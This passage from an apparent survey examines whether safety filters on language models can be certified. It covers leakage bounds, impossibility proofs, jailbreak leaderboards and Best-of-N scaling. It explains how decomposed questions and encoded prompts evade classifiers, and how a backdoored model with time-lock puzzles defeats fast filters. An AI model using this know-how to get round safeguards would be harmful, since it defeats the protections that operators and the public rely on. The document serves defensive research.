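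With the classifier as the guide, the model scores almost as well as the 72.5% it gets with no certificate, but there is no limit on how many texts can have a loose bound. The classifier scores how medical a text looks and doesn't give a probability. The derivation above works for any positive score that depends only on the answer, so the bound is still valid for each text. A language model's probabilities add up to 1 over all possible texts, so at most a million texts can have a probability of one in a million or more. But a classifier can give a high score to any number of forbidden texts, so good results on a test collection are weaker evidence about texts outside it.

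Neither kind of guide can separate harmful medical answers from harmless ones very well. Zhang and colleagues had a model write convincing explanations for wrong answers to PubMedQA questions. Given one true and one false explanation, the classifier guide would rank them correctly about 92% of the time and VALID's guide about 80%, compared with 84% for an existing language model with no extra training. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that VALID can stop a model from discussing other topics but probably can't make it behave well on its own topic. The guide also makes mistakes because it doesn't see the prompt. For example, "Once a year" is a good answer to how often to file a tax return but a bad answer to how often to shower.

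### From one text to a query budget

A bound that holds for every prompt is easy to combine with a query budget. Suppose a forbidden text has a bound of 10^-9 and an attacker may send 100,000 adaptive queries. The model draws new randomness for each answer, so by the composition rule the attacker obtains that text with probability at most

100,000 × 10^-9 = 10^-4

Among the guarantees for language models so far, this is the closest to the kind of statement a defender wants.

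Unfortunately, it covers only one exact text. An attacker who wants a recipe will accept it in any wording, and the bounds for different wordings add up. If every wording has a bound of 10^-9, the totals are:

| Acceptable wordings | Bound for one query | Bound for 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 10% |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | no guarantee |
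| 1 billion | no guarantee | no guarantee |

A billion wordings is not many, because a paragraph with 30 places where either of two words would do has 2^30 versions, slightly more than a billion.

The same problem affects an example that Emde and colleagues give to help companies choose ε. A service that handles ten requests per second receives about 315 million a year. If the company can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, they suggest an ε of about 10^-9. This works for a single forbidden text, but for a set of 1,000 texts, each at the limit, the bound allows about 315 forbidden answers a year.

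In principle, a defender could add up the bounds over all forbidden texts. For texts of N tokens, the total is T · 2^(kN) times the probability that the guide would write any forbidden text of that length. With k = 3, T = 1 and N = 100, 2^(kN) is about 10^90, so a total bound of 10^-9 requires that probability to be below about 10^-99. Sampling could not confirm a probability that small. Emde and colleagues call the sum intractable and instead certify the worst text in a finite test collection.

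Their measurements show how different the two quantities are. At the threshold that best separated medical texts from others, the typical off-topic text had a bound 10^19 times lower than its probability under the unguarded model, yet about 1% of off-topic texts still passed the test. Both can be true because any particular long answer is improbable even when an answer on that topic is certain. A model asked for a poem about the sea will write one, but the chance that it matches a particular poem written down beforehand is practically zero. For an attacker who would accept any off-topic answer, the 1% is therefore the relevant figure, and the attacker may well find prompts for which the rate is higher.

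Almost nothing is off-topic for a general-purpose assistant, so its guide would have to assign enough probability to ordinary answers about chemistry, biology and computer security to let them through. Dangerous answers on those subjects use much of the same language. In the example with k = 3, the bound guarantees nothing once the guide gives a forbidden text an average probability of 1/8 per token. A lower k would restore the bound, but the service would refuse more good answers.

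### Blocking a text and withholding knowledge

A defender could avoid the problem of wordings by having a program judge the content of each answer. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) defines a certificate which requires that no prompt up to a given length can produce an output that a fixed judge classifies as a leak. But the definition covers only a single prompt and its answer, so an attacker could still ask several questions, receive an acceptable answer to each, and combine the answers.

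Suppose a company has chosen Leeds, York or Hull for a new factory. It already owns land in York and Hull, so only a decision for Leeds needs to stay secret. Someone asks the company's chatbot whether Hull has been ruled out, then asks the same about York in a new conversation. The chatbot says yes both times. Neither answer reveals the location on its own, so a classifier that correctly blocks every answer revealing it would allow both. The person can then work out that the factory is going to Leeds, so the classifier has failed to protect the secret even though it judged each answer correctly.

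*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A "security adversary" tries to make the model produce a forbidden text and either succeeds or fails. An "inferential adversary" tries to become more certain of a forbidden fact, and no single answer has to contain it. Blocking forbidden texts stops only the security adversary. To stop an inferential adversary, the defender has to limit how much the attacker can learn from all the answers combined, given what they already knew.

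They measure this by comparing the attacker's belief in the harmful answer before the conversation, p_before, with their belief afterwards, p_after:

leakage = p_after · log(p_after/p_before)

The factor in front gives more weight to beliefs that end up strong. A rise from 10% to 90% counts 100 times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold increases. With logarithms to base 2, the first answer about the factory raises the belief in Leeds from 1/3 to 1/2 and leaks about 0.29 bits. Both answers together raise it to 1 and leak 1.58 bits.

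Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry. They used only questions that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged when asked directly. Small language models acted as the attacker and questioned a much larger model, while Llama Guard checked both prompts and answers. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, an attack that collected answers to smaller questions had a mean leakage of 0.95 on biology, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, a conventional jailbreak. On chemistry the figures were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker, the attack using smaller questions did significantly better than PAIR on both subjects.

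Each attack took only about six queries. On biology, Mistral's attacks with small questions triggered 0.34 flags on average, and Llama's triggered 0.03. If a service closed accounts at the third flag, these averages would allow roughly nine attacks per account with Mistral and 100 with Llama. The experiment shows that a classifier can miss most of an attack because most of the questions really are harmless. It doesn't show how much practical help the answers gave, because picking the right option out of four is much easier than carrying out a dangerous process.

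### How leakage adds up

A defender would like to bound the total leakage by limiting the leakage of each answer and multiplying by the number of queries. Glukhov and colleagues average the leakage over the possible answers, since the attacker doesn't know the answers before asking. They require this average to be at most ε for any question and any attacker in a stated class. They prove in Theorem 5.3 that k questions chosen in advance leak at most k·ε, plus a term for any dependence between the answers that the underlying facts don't explain. That term is zero if the underlying facts determine every answer.

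The factory example shows that the theorem is wrong as stated. Suppose the chatbot answers only the two questions about Hull and York, and the attacker starts with equal belief in all three cities. Each question gets a yes with probability 2/3, which leaks 0.29 bits. A no rules out Leeds and leaks nothing harmful. The average leak is about 0.195 bits per question, so the theorem's bound for both questions is 0.39 bits. But both answers are yes with probability 1/3, and together they then leak 1.58 bits, so the average leak from both questions is 0.53 bits, which exceeds the bound.

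The end of the proof mistakenly sums over all possible answers, although the measure counts only harmful ones. If we count information about all three cities, each question reveals 0.92 bits on average and the two together reveal 1.58 bits, which is less than the sum of 1.84. The theorem is therefore correct for ordinary mutual information, but not for the measure that Glukhov and colleagues prefer.

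Requiring the limit ε to hold for every belief the attacker could reach along the way, not just the one they start with, fixes this. After one yes, the attacker gives Leeds a probability of 1/2, and the second question leaks 0.5 bits on average. With ε = 0.5, the limit for two questions is 1 bit, which is above 0.53. The stricter condition also covers attackers who choose each question after seeing the last answer, because each step starts from a belief the condition covers. For the guarantee to hold, each answer must depend only on the question, the facts and new randomness.

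A limit on leakage also limits the probability of success. Suppose an attacker initially assigns 1% probability to the harmful answer, and success means raising that to at least 90%. Each success contributes at least 0.9 × log2(90), or about 5.8 bits, to the average, and failures can reduce the average only slightly. If total leakage is at most 0.05 bits, the attacker's probability of success is at most about 1%.

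### The price in usefulness

The simplest way to meet such a limit is to withhold answers at random. Glukhov and colleagues describe a service that gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns an empty one. If the most revealing answer leaks m bits on average, setting t = ε/m keeps every query within the limit ε. But the service is then only t times as useful to honest users, assuming empty answers are worthless to them.

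Suppose m is 0.5 bits and the defender wants to keep total leakage below 0.05 bits over 100 queries. Then ε is 0.0005 and t is 0.1%, so an honest user who asks once gets an answer one time in 1,000. An attacker who asks the same question 100 times has a 9.5% chance of getting an answer, far higher than the honest user's, even though the guarantee holds.

The service could apply this rule only to questions that might contribute to something harmful, but it would need to know which questions those are and how much the worst of them could reveal to someone with any plausible background knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues assume this worst case is known when they set t, but nobody has a way to calculate it for a general-purpose model.

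They also prove a limit on usefulness for any method that keeps leakage below ε, however clever it is. Suppose an honest user wants to learn about some question of their own. For any harmful question, what an answer tells this user is at most the sum of three amounts:

- ε, the permitted leakage
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the harmful one
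- what the answer reveals about harmless answers to the harmful question

For a question about poetry, the second amount is large because knowing how to make a nerve agent doesn't help answer it, so the limit has no practical effect. The second amount may be small when a toxicologist asks how nerve agents act on the body, since anyone who fully understood the weapon would already know much of the answer. If the third amount is also small, no method can give the toxicologist much information while keeping leakage low.

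Glukhov and colleagues compare this with the history of data privacy. Organisations used to remove names from records before publishing them, but researchers could still identify people from unusual combinations of other details. Differential privacy solved much of that problem by adding noise, which works because most analysts want averages that hardly depend on any one person. Noise is less promising for safety classifiers, because the toxicologist and the attacker may need the same fact and noise would hide it from both.

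## Impossibility results and what they leave open

The guarantees described so far cover only small changes to a prompt or narrow kinds of output. Several researchers have tried to prove that no filter for a general-purpose model can do much better. Some claim only that a successful attack exists, which leaves open how many queries an attacker needs to find it. Others describe an attacker who succeeds with the first query, so a query limit doesn't help.

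### The appeal to Gödel

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them. Apostol Vassilev works at NIST, the US standards agency, and the journal IEEE Security & Privacy published Vassilev's article in May 2026. The argument adapts the work of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. It has five steps:

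1. A policy divides prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A checker accepts a statement about a prompt only if the statement comes with a valid proof.
2. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to one of them makes a longer one.
3. There are only finitely many programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many unacceptable prompts x, it is true that "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
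4. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some x. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such an x, and output it. If n is a million, storing n takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, a program far shorter than n outputs x, which contradicts the statement.
5. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any x, although it is true for infinitely many.

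The mathematician Gregory Chaitin published this form of Gödel's argument in 1974, and it is sound if the checker never accepts a false statement. It doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that adversarial prompts will evade any policy, because the unprovable statement is about how far a prompt can be compressed, which a filter doesn't need to determine.

Suppose a policy forbids exactly the prompts that contain the word "bomb". A text search enforces this policy without error. All five steps still apply, because infinitely many prompts contain the word and, for large n, the checker can't verify the statement for any of them. So the theorem holds for this policy even though no forbidden prompt gets past the filter.

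The search in step 4 also has to recognise unacceptable prompts. Vassilev defines these as the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the theorem describes prompts that the filter has already stopped. If "unacceptable" meant harmful instead, the proof would require a program that recognises every harmful prompt, and Vassilev wants to show that nobody can build one.

Vassilev extends the theorem to models that can read only a limited amount of text at once. But such models have only finitely many possible prompts, so a table listing the right decision for each would be a perfect filter. A perfect filter is therefore logically possible, but the table would be far too large to build.

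Vassilev's informal argument about ambiguity is more convincing. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a question from a historian, a question from an academic cryptographer or an attacker's request for instructions. A filter that sees only this sentence has to treat all three people alike, so it either helps the attacker or refuses the other two. Such mistakes are hard to avoid under any policy about meaning, whether or not Gödel's theorem applies.

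### Existence and a limited number of queries

Every useful filter may well have some prompt that gets past it, although this proof doesn't establish that. An attacker limited to q queries would still have to find such a prompt.

Even if every version of the filter has a prompt that works, that prompt may differ from version to version. The blind success probability, p0, is large only if a single prompt works against many versions. Suppose a secret key selects one of 2^40 equally likely versions, each with a single flaw that no other version shares. Every version is breakable, but p0 is only 2^-40. If failed attempts reveal nothing else, the bound q · p0 limits an attacker with 1,000 queries to about a one-in-a-billion chance of success. A filter that lets through every tenth attempt also has a working prompt for every version, so the existence of such prompts puts almost no limit on P_q,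 the highest probability of success with q queries.

Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't help attackers find such a prompt. In NIST's announcement of the article, he says the goal is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. He proposes having "red teams" constantly look for weaknesses before attackers find them, continually updating the guardrails, and planning how to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

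This goal depends on a bound on P_q. If each query costs an attacker at least c and the attacker can spend B, then q is at most B/c. At 50 cents per query, including the cost of replacing closed accounts, $5,000 buys 10,000 queries. The defender then needs P_q to be small at q = 10,000, and Vassilev's theorem doesn't rule that out. Attackers who share what they find can afford more queries, though. If 1,000 users split the $50,000 cost of discovering a universal jailbreak, each pays $50. NIST also warns in its announcement that a weakness found in one company's system soon leads to attacks on other systems that share it.

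Updating guardrails can make attacks harder, because a prompt that worked against the old version may fail against the new one. How much harder depends on how many of the old flaws remain.

### Filters that are faster than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that is much worse for the defender. It concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. The filter's developer can query the model but can't see its weights.

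The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In a standard one, the solver starts with a number r, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by n, and repeats this t times. Cryptographers believe that without the prime factors of n, nobody can do this much faster than one squaring at a time, even with many computers. The puzzle's maker chose those factors and can use them to take a shortcut.

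For r = 2, n = 35 and t = 10, the slow method takes ten squarings. Someone who knows that 35 = 5 × 7 can replace the exponent 2^10 = 1,024 with its remainder after division by (5 − 1)(7 − 1) = 24, which is 16. Computing 2^16 then takes only four squarings. Both methods give the answer 16. With an n of several hundred digits, the shortcut takes a few thousand steps even if t is a trillion.

Ball and colleagues start with any model M and any program G that writes sufficiently varied harmless prompts. They prove that there is a modified model M′ and an attacker's program G′ with these properties:

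- M′ behaves exactly like M on almost all prompts from G.
- For each harmful request on a list, G′ writes a prompt that makes M′ respond much as M would respond to the request itself.
- No sufficiently fast filter can reliably tell the prompts written by G′ from those written by G, assuming the puzzle is secure.

A language model uses random bits to choose among likely next words. In the proof, G′ replaces those bits with a locked puzzle that contains the harmful request. The proof assumes that the puzzle looks random to anyone without the time to solve it, so to them the finished text looks like one of G's harmless prompts. M′ recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and follows the request. A fast filter that could spot these prompts could also distinguish a locked puzzle from random bits, which would contradict the assumption.

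Suppose a filter flags a share f of the harmless prompts, and its flag rates for the two programs differ by at most δ. It then flags at most f + δ of the attacker's prompts, so

p0 ≥ 1 − f − δ

With f and δ both at 1%, the first query gets past the filter at least 98% of the time, so the attacker can succeed without learning anything from the answers. Closing accounts after a few flags doesn't help, because the attacker is flagged at nearly the same rate as an honest user. To stop 90% of these attacks, the filter would have to refuse at least 89% of the harmless prompts. The theorem shows that δ shrinks as the puzzle's numbers get longer, but it doesn't give a value for δ at any particular puzzle size.

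### Whether deployed models are like the one in the proof

M′ is unusual because it needs the exact probabilities with which G chooses its words and must do a long calculation without error. In the 2025 proof, the hidden message is so short that it amounts to an entry number in a list of harmful requests that M′ already stores. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce such a model. An ordinary model would need instructions in the prompt for recovering the message, and the filter could read them.

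In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) reply that an outside body may have to filter models whose weights it can't see. Its filter would have to work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough to rule it out. This is a good argument for the paper's recommendation to give auditors access to the weights. A counterexample is less of a problem for a company that filters its own model, because its filter only has to work for that model.

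The 2025 version also argues that flaws which look contrived can turn out to matter. In 2016, someone stole over $60 million by exploiting a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency). The flaw had once seemed a theoretical curiosity. The theft is a reason to take the construction seriously, but it doesn't show that any deployed model behaves like M′.

The defender can also give the filter as much computing power as the model. The filter could then solve the puzzle itself, and the theorem would no longer apply. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a powerful filter could use it in place of the model, and would have to make sure the filter itself is safe. But a filter only has to return yes or no, so a developer might reasonably trust it more than a model that writes whole answers.

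The larger problem is compute. Cunningham and colleagues built a system that uses a low-compute probe to select which exchanges need a closer check. If a low-compute first stage had only the prompt as input, it couldn't distinguish the attacker's prompts from harmless ones, so the filter that uses more compute would have to check every exchange.

It is unclear how much weaker than the model a filter must be for the theorem to apply. The theorem covers filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where t is the number of steps the model spends on the puzzle and ε is some unspecified number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model spent a trillion steps, the theorem would cover filters limited to well under a million. Ball and colleagues point out that Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta with about 12 billion parameters, is much smaller than leading models. But even a filter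 a hundred times smaller than its model might be too powerful for the theorem to apply.

Giving the filter more computing power doesn't help against two related constructions. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and the proof needs only one-way functions. In the other, anyone can encrypt a request with the model's public key, and the proof needs public-key encryption. In both cases, no practical filter can reliably recognise the attacker's prompts, because the key that decrypts them is inside the model. However, someone would first have to build this hidden behaviour into the model.

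Rewriting the prompt, as smoothing defences do, may not remove a hidden message. Ball and colleagues prove this using watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in text. If a watermark survives a certain class of edits, a filter that makes only those edits can't remove it, and a malicious developer can build a model that responds harmfully whenever it detects the watermark. They note that no known watermark survives every possible edit, so thorough rewriting might still work.

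None of these theorems covers a filter that reads the model's activations. When M′ unlocks a harmful request, the request appears in its activations, and a probe like the one Cunningham and colleagues use might detect it there, though nobody has proved that it would.

The 2026 paper also tested two real filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them and ShieldGemma let through 79%. When the researchers encoded the prompts in simple ways, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88% and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%, depending on the encoding. These results show that the filters are weak, but they are poor evidence for the theorem, because undoing such an encoding takes almost no computing power and the filters probably failed because of gaps in their training. The percentages count every prompt that got past the filter, whether or not a model then gave a harmful answer.

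### Answers whose harm nobody can recognise in time

An output filter can catch M′ if M′ gives a plainly harmful answer to the unlocked request, so Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters. For any sufficiently varied model M, there is a model M′ and a measure of harm H′ such that M′ gives answers that H′ rates as harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from M's ordinary answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

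In this proof, M′ hides a locked puzzle in its answer, and H′ rates the answer by the puzzle's contents. H′ doesn't have to be quick to compute, because it represents the answer's eventual real-world consequences. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients.

The theorem is less relevant to an attacker who wants a recipe for a weapon, because the attacker must be able to read the answer. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build when it is easy to judge whether an answer is harmful. Their construction also works with a shorter puzzle, but this hides the harm only from filters that have too little time to solve it. A patient attacker could then take a week to unlock an answer that the filter had to judge in a second. A query limit would not prevent this, because the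 attacker needs only one answer.

### Undecidable censorship

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filtering by meaning, which they call semantic censorship, is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it correctly in every case. They apply Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has that behaviour.

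A program could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and delete the user's files if it finds one. It would delete the files only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is false. A filter that judged every program correctly would have to settle that conjecture and every similar problem.

Rice's theorem rules out only a filter that never allows a harmful program and never blocks a harmless one. If a filter allows a program only after proving it harmless, no harmful program gets through, however many queries the attacker sends. Such a filter has a higher false positive rate, because it can't find proofs for some harmless programs. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because prompts have a maximum length and computers have limited memory. They still expect the problem to be hard in practice, as it is for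 antivirus software.

Another theorem does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. For any allowed text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the allowed one, and the user might know how to reverse it. The filter can't rule this out by looking at the answer, so it has to forbid the allowed text too. By this argument, a filter must either allow everything or forbid everything.

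The theorem's weak point is the step from what a user might know to what a filter has to forbid. "The weather is nice today" can stand for an entire recipe only if the user's codebook lists the recipe next to that sentence, in which case the user already has the recipe. A general-purpose code doesn't require the user to have the recipe, but the model has to apply the code correctly, and Cunningham and colleagues found that disguises can make a model much worse at answering. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the theorem covers only filters that look at the answer alone, not methods that consider the prompt as well, as an exchange classifier does.

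A query limit can help a great deal in the most extreme case covered by the impossibility results, where the filter allows only the answers "yes" and "no". An attacker could still try to extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, but a text of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 queries. With 100 queries, the attacker receives at most 100 bits. If the best blind guess at the text is right with probability 2^-2000, the counting bound limits the attacker's chance of success to 2^-1900. The protection is much weaker if the attacker needs only a few bits, such as the location of a factory, or if each answer can be a whole paragraph.

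### Guarantees that survive

The table lists what each result requires and which guarantees remain possible where it applies.

| Result | Main assumptions | What it rules out | Bounded guarantee that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev, on guardrails | The checker accepts only true statements | Proving every true statement about how far prompts can be compressed | Any bound on P_q, because the theorem doesn't show that a harmful prompt gets through |
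| Ball and colleagues, on fast prompt filters | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the filter is much faster than the model | One fast prompt filter that works for every model | Bounds for a particular model, or for filters that match its computing power, read its internal values or check its answers |
| Ball and colleagues, on models with a hidden key | One-way functions or public-key encryption exist, and someone has built a hidden trigger into the model | Any practical prompt filter that can't see inside the model | Bounds for filters that read internal values or check answers |
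| Ball and colleagues, on output filters | Time-lock puzzles exist, and harm may take too long to recognise | Any efficient filter for that kind of harm | Bounds for harm that a judge can recognise from the text |
| Glukhov and colleagues, on programs | Unlimited memory and running time | A filter that judges every program correctly | P_q = 0 for a filter that blocks every program it can't prove harmless, with more false positives |
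| Glukhov and colleagues, on answers | The model can apply any code, and the filter sees only the answer | Any filter that allows some answers and forbids others | A limit on how much an attacker can extract with q short answers |

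## Estimating success under a budget from a finite number of tests

None of the guarantees so far covers a general-purpose safety classifier that receives freely worded prompts. A developer can still attack such a classifier, count how many attempts get through, and use statistics to bound the success rate of further attempts of the same kind.

### The rule of three

Suppose every attempt gets through with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others, and a tester makes n attempts without a single success. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The tester rules out every value of p that would make a clean run happen less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

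(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so with 95% confidence

p ≤ 3/n

If n independent attempts all fail, the success rate per attempt is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failed attempts, the bound is about 0.3%. But if the true rate were 0.3%, an attacker who also made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%. The same holds for every test size when the attacker makes as many attempts as the tester, because 3/n is approximately the rate at which n attempts all fail only 5% of the time.

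To keep an attacker with q attempts below a 5% chance of success, the tester needs (1 − p)^q to be at least 0.95. Combining this with the equation above gives n/q ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58, so the tester needs roughly 60 clean tests for every attempt the attacker may make. For a 1% limit, the tester needs about 300 per attempt.

| Attacker's attempts (q) | Clean tests for a 5% limit | Clean tests for a 1% limit |
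|---|---|---|
| 10 | 584 | 2,981 |
| 100 | 5,841 | 29,808 |
| 1,000 | 58,404 | 298,073 |

These numbers are high partly because the rule assumes the highest success rate that the tests don't rule out. If we instead start by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after 1,000 clean tests, the next 1,000 attempts have about a 50% chance of including at least one success, rather than 95%. Lowering that chance to 5% would take only 19 clean tests for each future attempt. But nobody has a good reason to think all success rates are equally likely, and a different starting assumption gives a different answer.

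The attempts also have to be independent. If a tester writes ten prompts and makes 100 trivial variations of each, the classifier may treat all the variations of a prompt alike. The 1,000 attempts then provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones, and if all ten fail, the success rate could still be as high as 26%.

Reusing old tests is a subtler mistake. Suppose three of 1,000 attempts get through, the developer retrains the classifier to block them, and the same 1,000 attempts then all fail. The rule of three doesn't apply to this result, because the developer used those attempts to adjust the classifier. The Kaggle competitors described earlier had the same problem when they tuned their models to a hidden test set. The developer needs 1,000 new attempts after each update.

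### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The research nonprofit FAR.AI published a large test of this kind in July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. On each model they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had put together by hand. They tested each model as the public uses it, with whatever filters its developer had added.

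A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it gets usable answers to at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the researchers first tried every combination on eight requests per domain, then tried the survivors on 24 more, and dropped any that failed on more than half. They tested only the remaining combinations on all 72.

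| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average spending per random jailbreak found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

By the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of random combinations are universal jailbreaks for either of the last two models. If the sample represents the whole collection evenly, up to 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still work. The 1,000 tests without a success support a 5% limit on an attacker's chance of success only if the attacker tries at most 17 random combinations, or 136 queries at eight requests each.

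FAR.AI uses the same result to estimate an attacker's costs in dollars. Its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that an attacker would likely have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for either model in this way, if one exists; the technical report gives $14,200. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of finding a first jailbreak by multiplying the price of a query, the number of queries spent on each combination, and the number of combinations an attacker tries before one works. They include a further factor that raises the cost if the successful combinations are near copies of each other. When none of the 1,000 combinations worked, they use the rule of three and calculate as if three had, so the attacker tries about 333 on average.

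This gives a lower limit on the average cost, which is weaker than a lower limit on every attacker's cost. If the success rate were 0.3%, about 63% of attackers would find a jailbreak for less than the average cost, and one in twenty would find one for less than about $730.

The number of queries per combination raises another doubt. Timm and colleagues compare two attackers, who need 103 queries to confirm that a combination is universal. One always uses all 103. The other first tries each combination on eight requests and continues only if it works on at least half. This screening lowers the estimated cost for Gemini in chemistry from $3,300 to $307. The saving should be larger still against a model that blocks nearly everything, because hardly any combination gets past the first eight requests. Yet the published floor is $14,200 for both attackers. If that figure is right for the attacker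 who always uses 103 queries, the formula gives the one who screens first a floor nearer $1,100.

The $58 and $278 in the table aren't directly comparable with the floor either, because they are the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The floor is based on the estimated cost of a first jailbreak, which is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. For Grok in the cyber domain, the launch post's average is $24, while the estimated cost of a first jailbreak is $206. Biology is an exception, because random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, and all four have the same floor. Timm and colleagues found that varying the assumptions behind their estimates changed the dollar amounts but not the order of the models, so the order is much better supported than any of the amounts.

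FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds it lists can reliably get practical help with weapons of mass destruction, explosives or cyberattacks. The standard covers only attacks fixed in advance, so it excludes those that adapt to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues say that meeting it doesn't make a model secure. They argue that failing it shows a lack of defences that other companies already use, a modest claim that a finite test can support.

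### How success grows with attempts

When some attempts succeed, a tester can try to predict how many more requests an attacker with a larger budget would break. As with resubmitted prompts, if each independent attempt on a request succeeds with probability θ, the probability that all N attempts fail is (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows.

A test collection contains many requests, some much harder than others, and its average behaves differently. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues tested a method called Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes many randomly altered attempts at each request. They measured the attack success rate, or ASR, which is the average share of requests broken within N attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, summarise the result as

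−log(ASR after N attempts) ≈ a · N^(−b)

where a and b depend on the model and on whether the attack uses text, images or sound. When the success rate is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the share of requests still unbroken. That share therefore falls as a power of N, which is far slower than an exponential.

To explain this, Schaeffer and colleagues looked at each of the 159 harmful requests in those tests separately. For each request, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. The power law appears only in the average, because a few very hard requests take far more attempts to succeed than the rest.

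The Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, makes the argument exact. Suppose θ varies across requests with a density proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1). A small α means that many requests have success rates close to zero. The average share of requests that survive N attempts is

S(N) = ∫ (1 − θ)^N · θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1) dθ / B(α, β)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and B(α, β) is the constant that makes the density add up to 1. The two powers of (1 − θ) combine into one, so the integral has the same form as B with β + N in place of β:

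S(N) = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The approximation holds for large N. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the average chance of success on one attempt is one in three. The table compares this collection with one in which every request has exactly that chance.

| Attempts per request | Unbroken, all requests equally hard | Unbroken, difficulty varies |
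|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27% |
| 100 | practically none | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 2.8% |

A test with one attempt per request can't tell these two collections apart.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the link doesn't depend on the Beta distribution. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of θ near zero behaves like θ^(b−1). Llama 3 8B was an exception in the 2024 tests because the attack success rate against it rose faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so no very hard requests slowed the average. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same slow polynomial decline from a purely theoretical model.

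The slow decline is less reassuring than it looks, because only an attacker who wants every answer on the list has to deal with the long tail of hard requests. An attacker who wants one particular answer faces only that request's exponential curve, which may be steep, and one who would accept any answer can start with the easiest request.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the Beta distribution to predict the results of large budgets from small ones. Their method, SABER, makes n attempts at each request and counts the successes. It then finds the values of α and β that best explain the counts, and extends the measured success rate to a larger budget N:

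predicted ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) · (n/N)^α

For example, if 20% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the share that survives 1,000 is 20% × 0.1^0.4, or about 8%. A larger α means that the remaining requests give way faster. (Feng and colleagues state the opposite at one point, which contradicts their own formula.)

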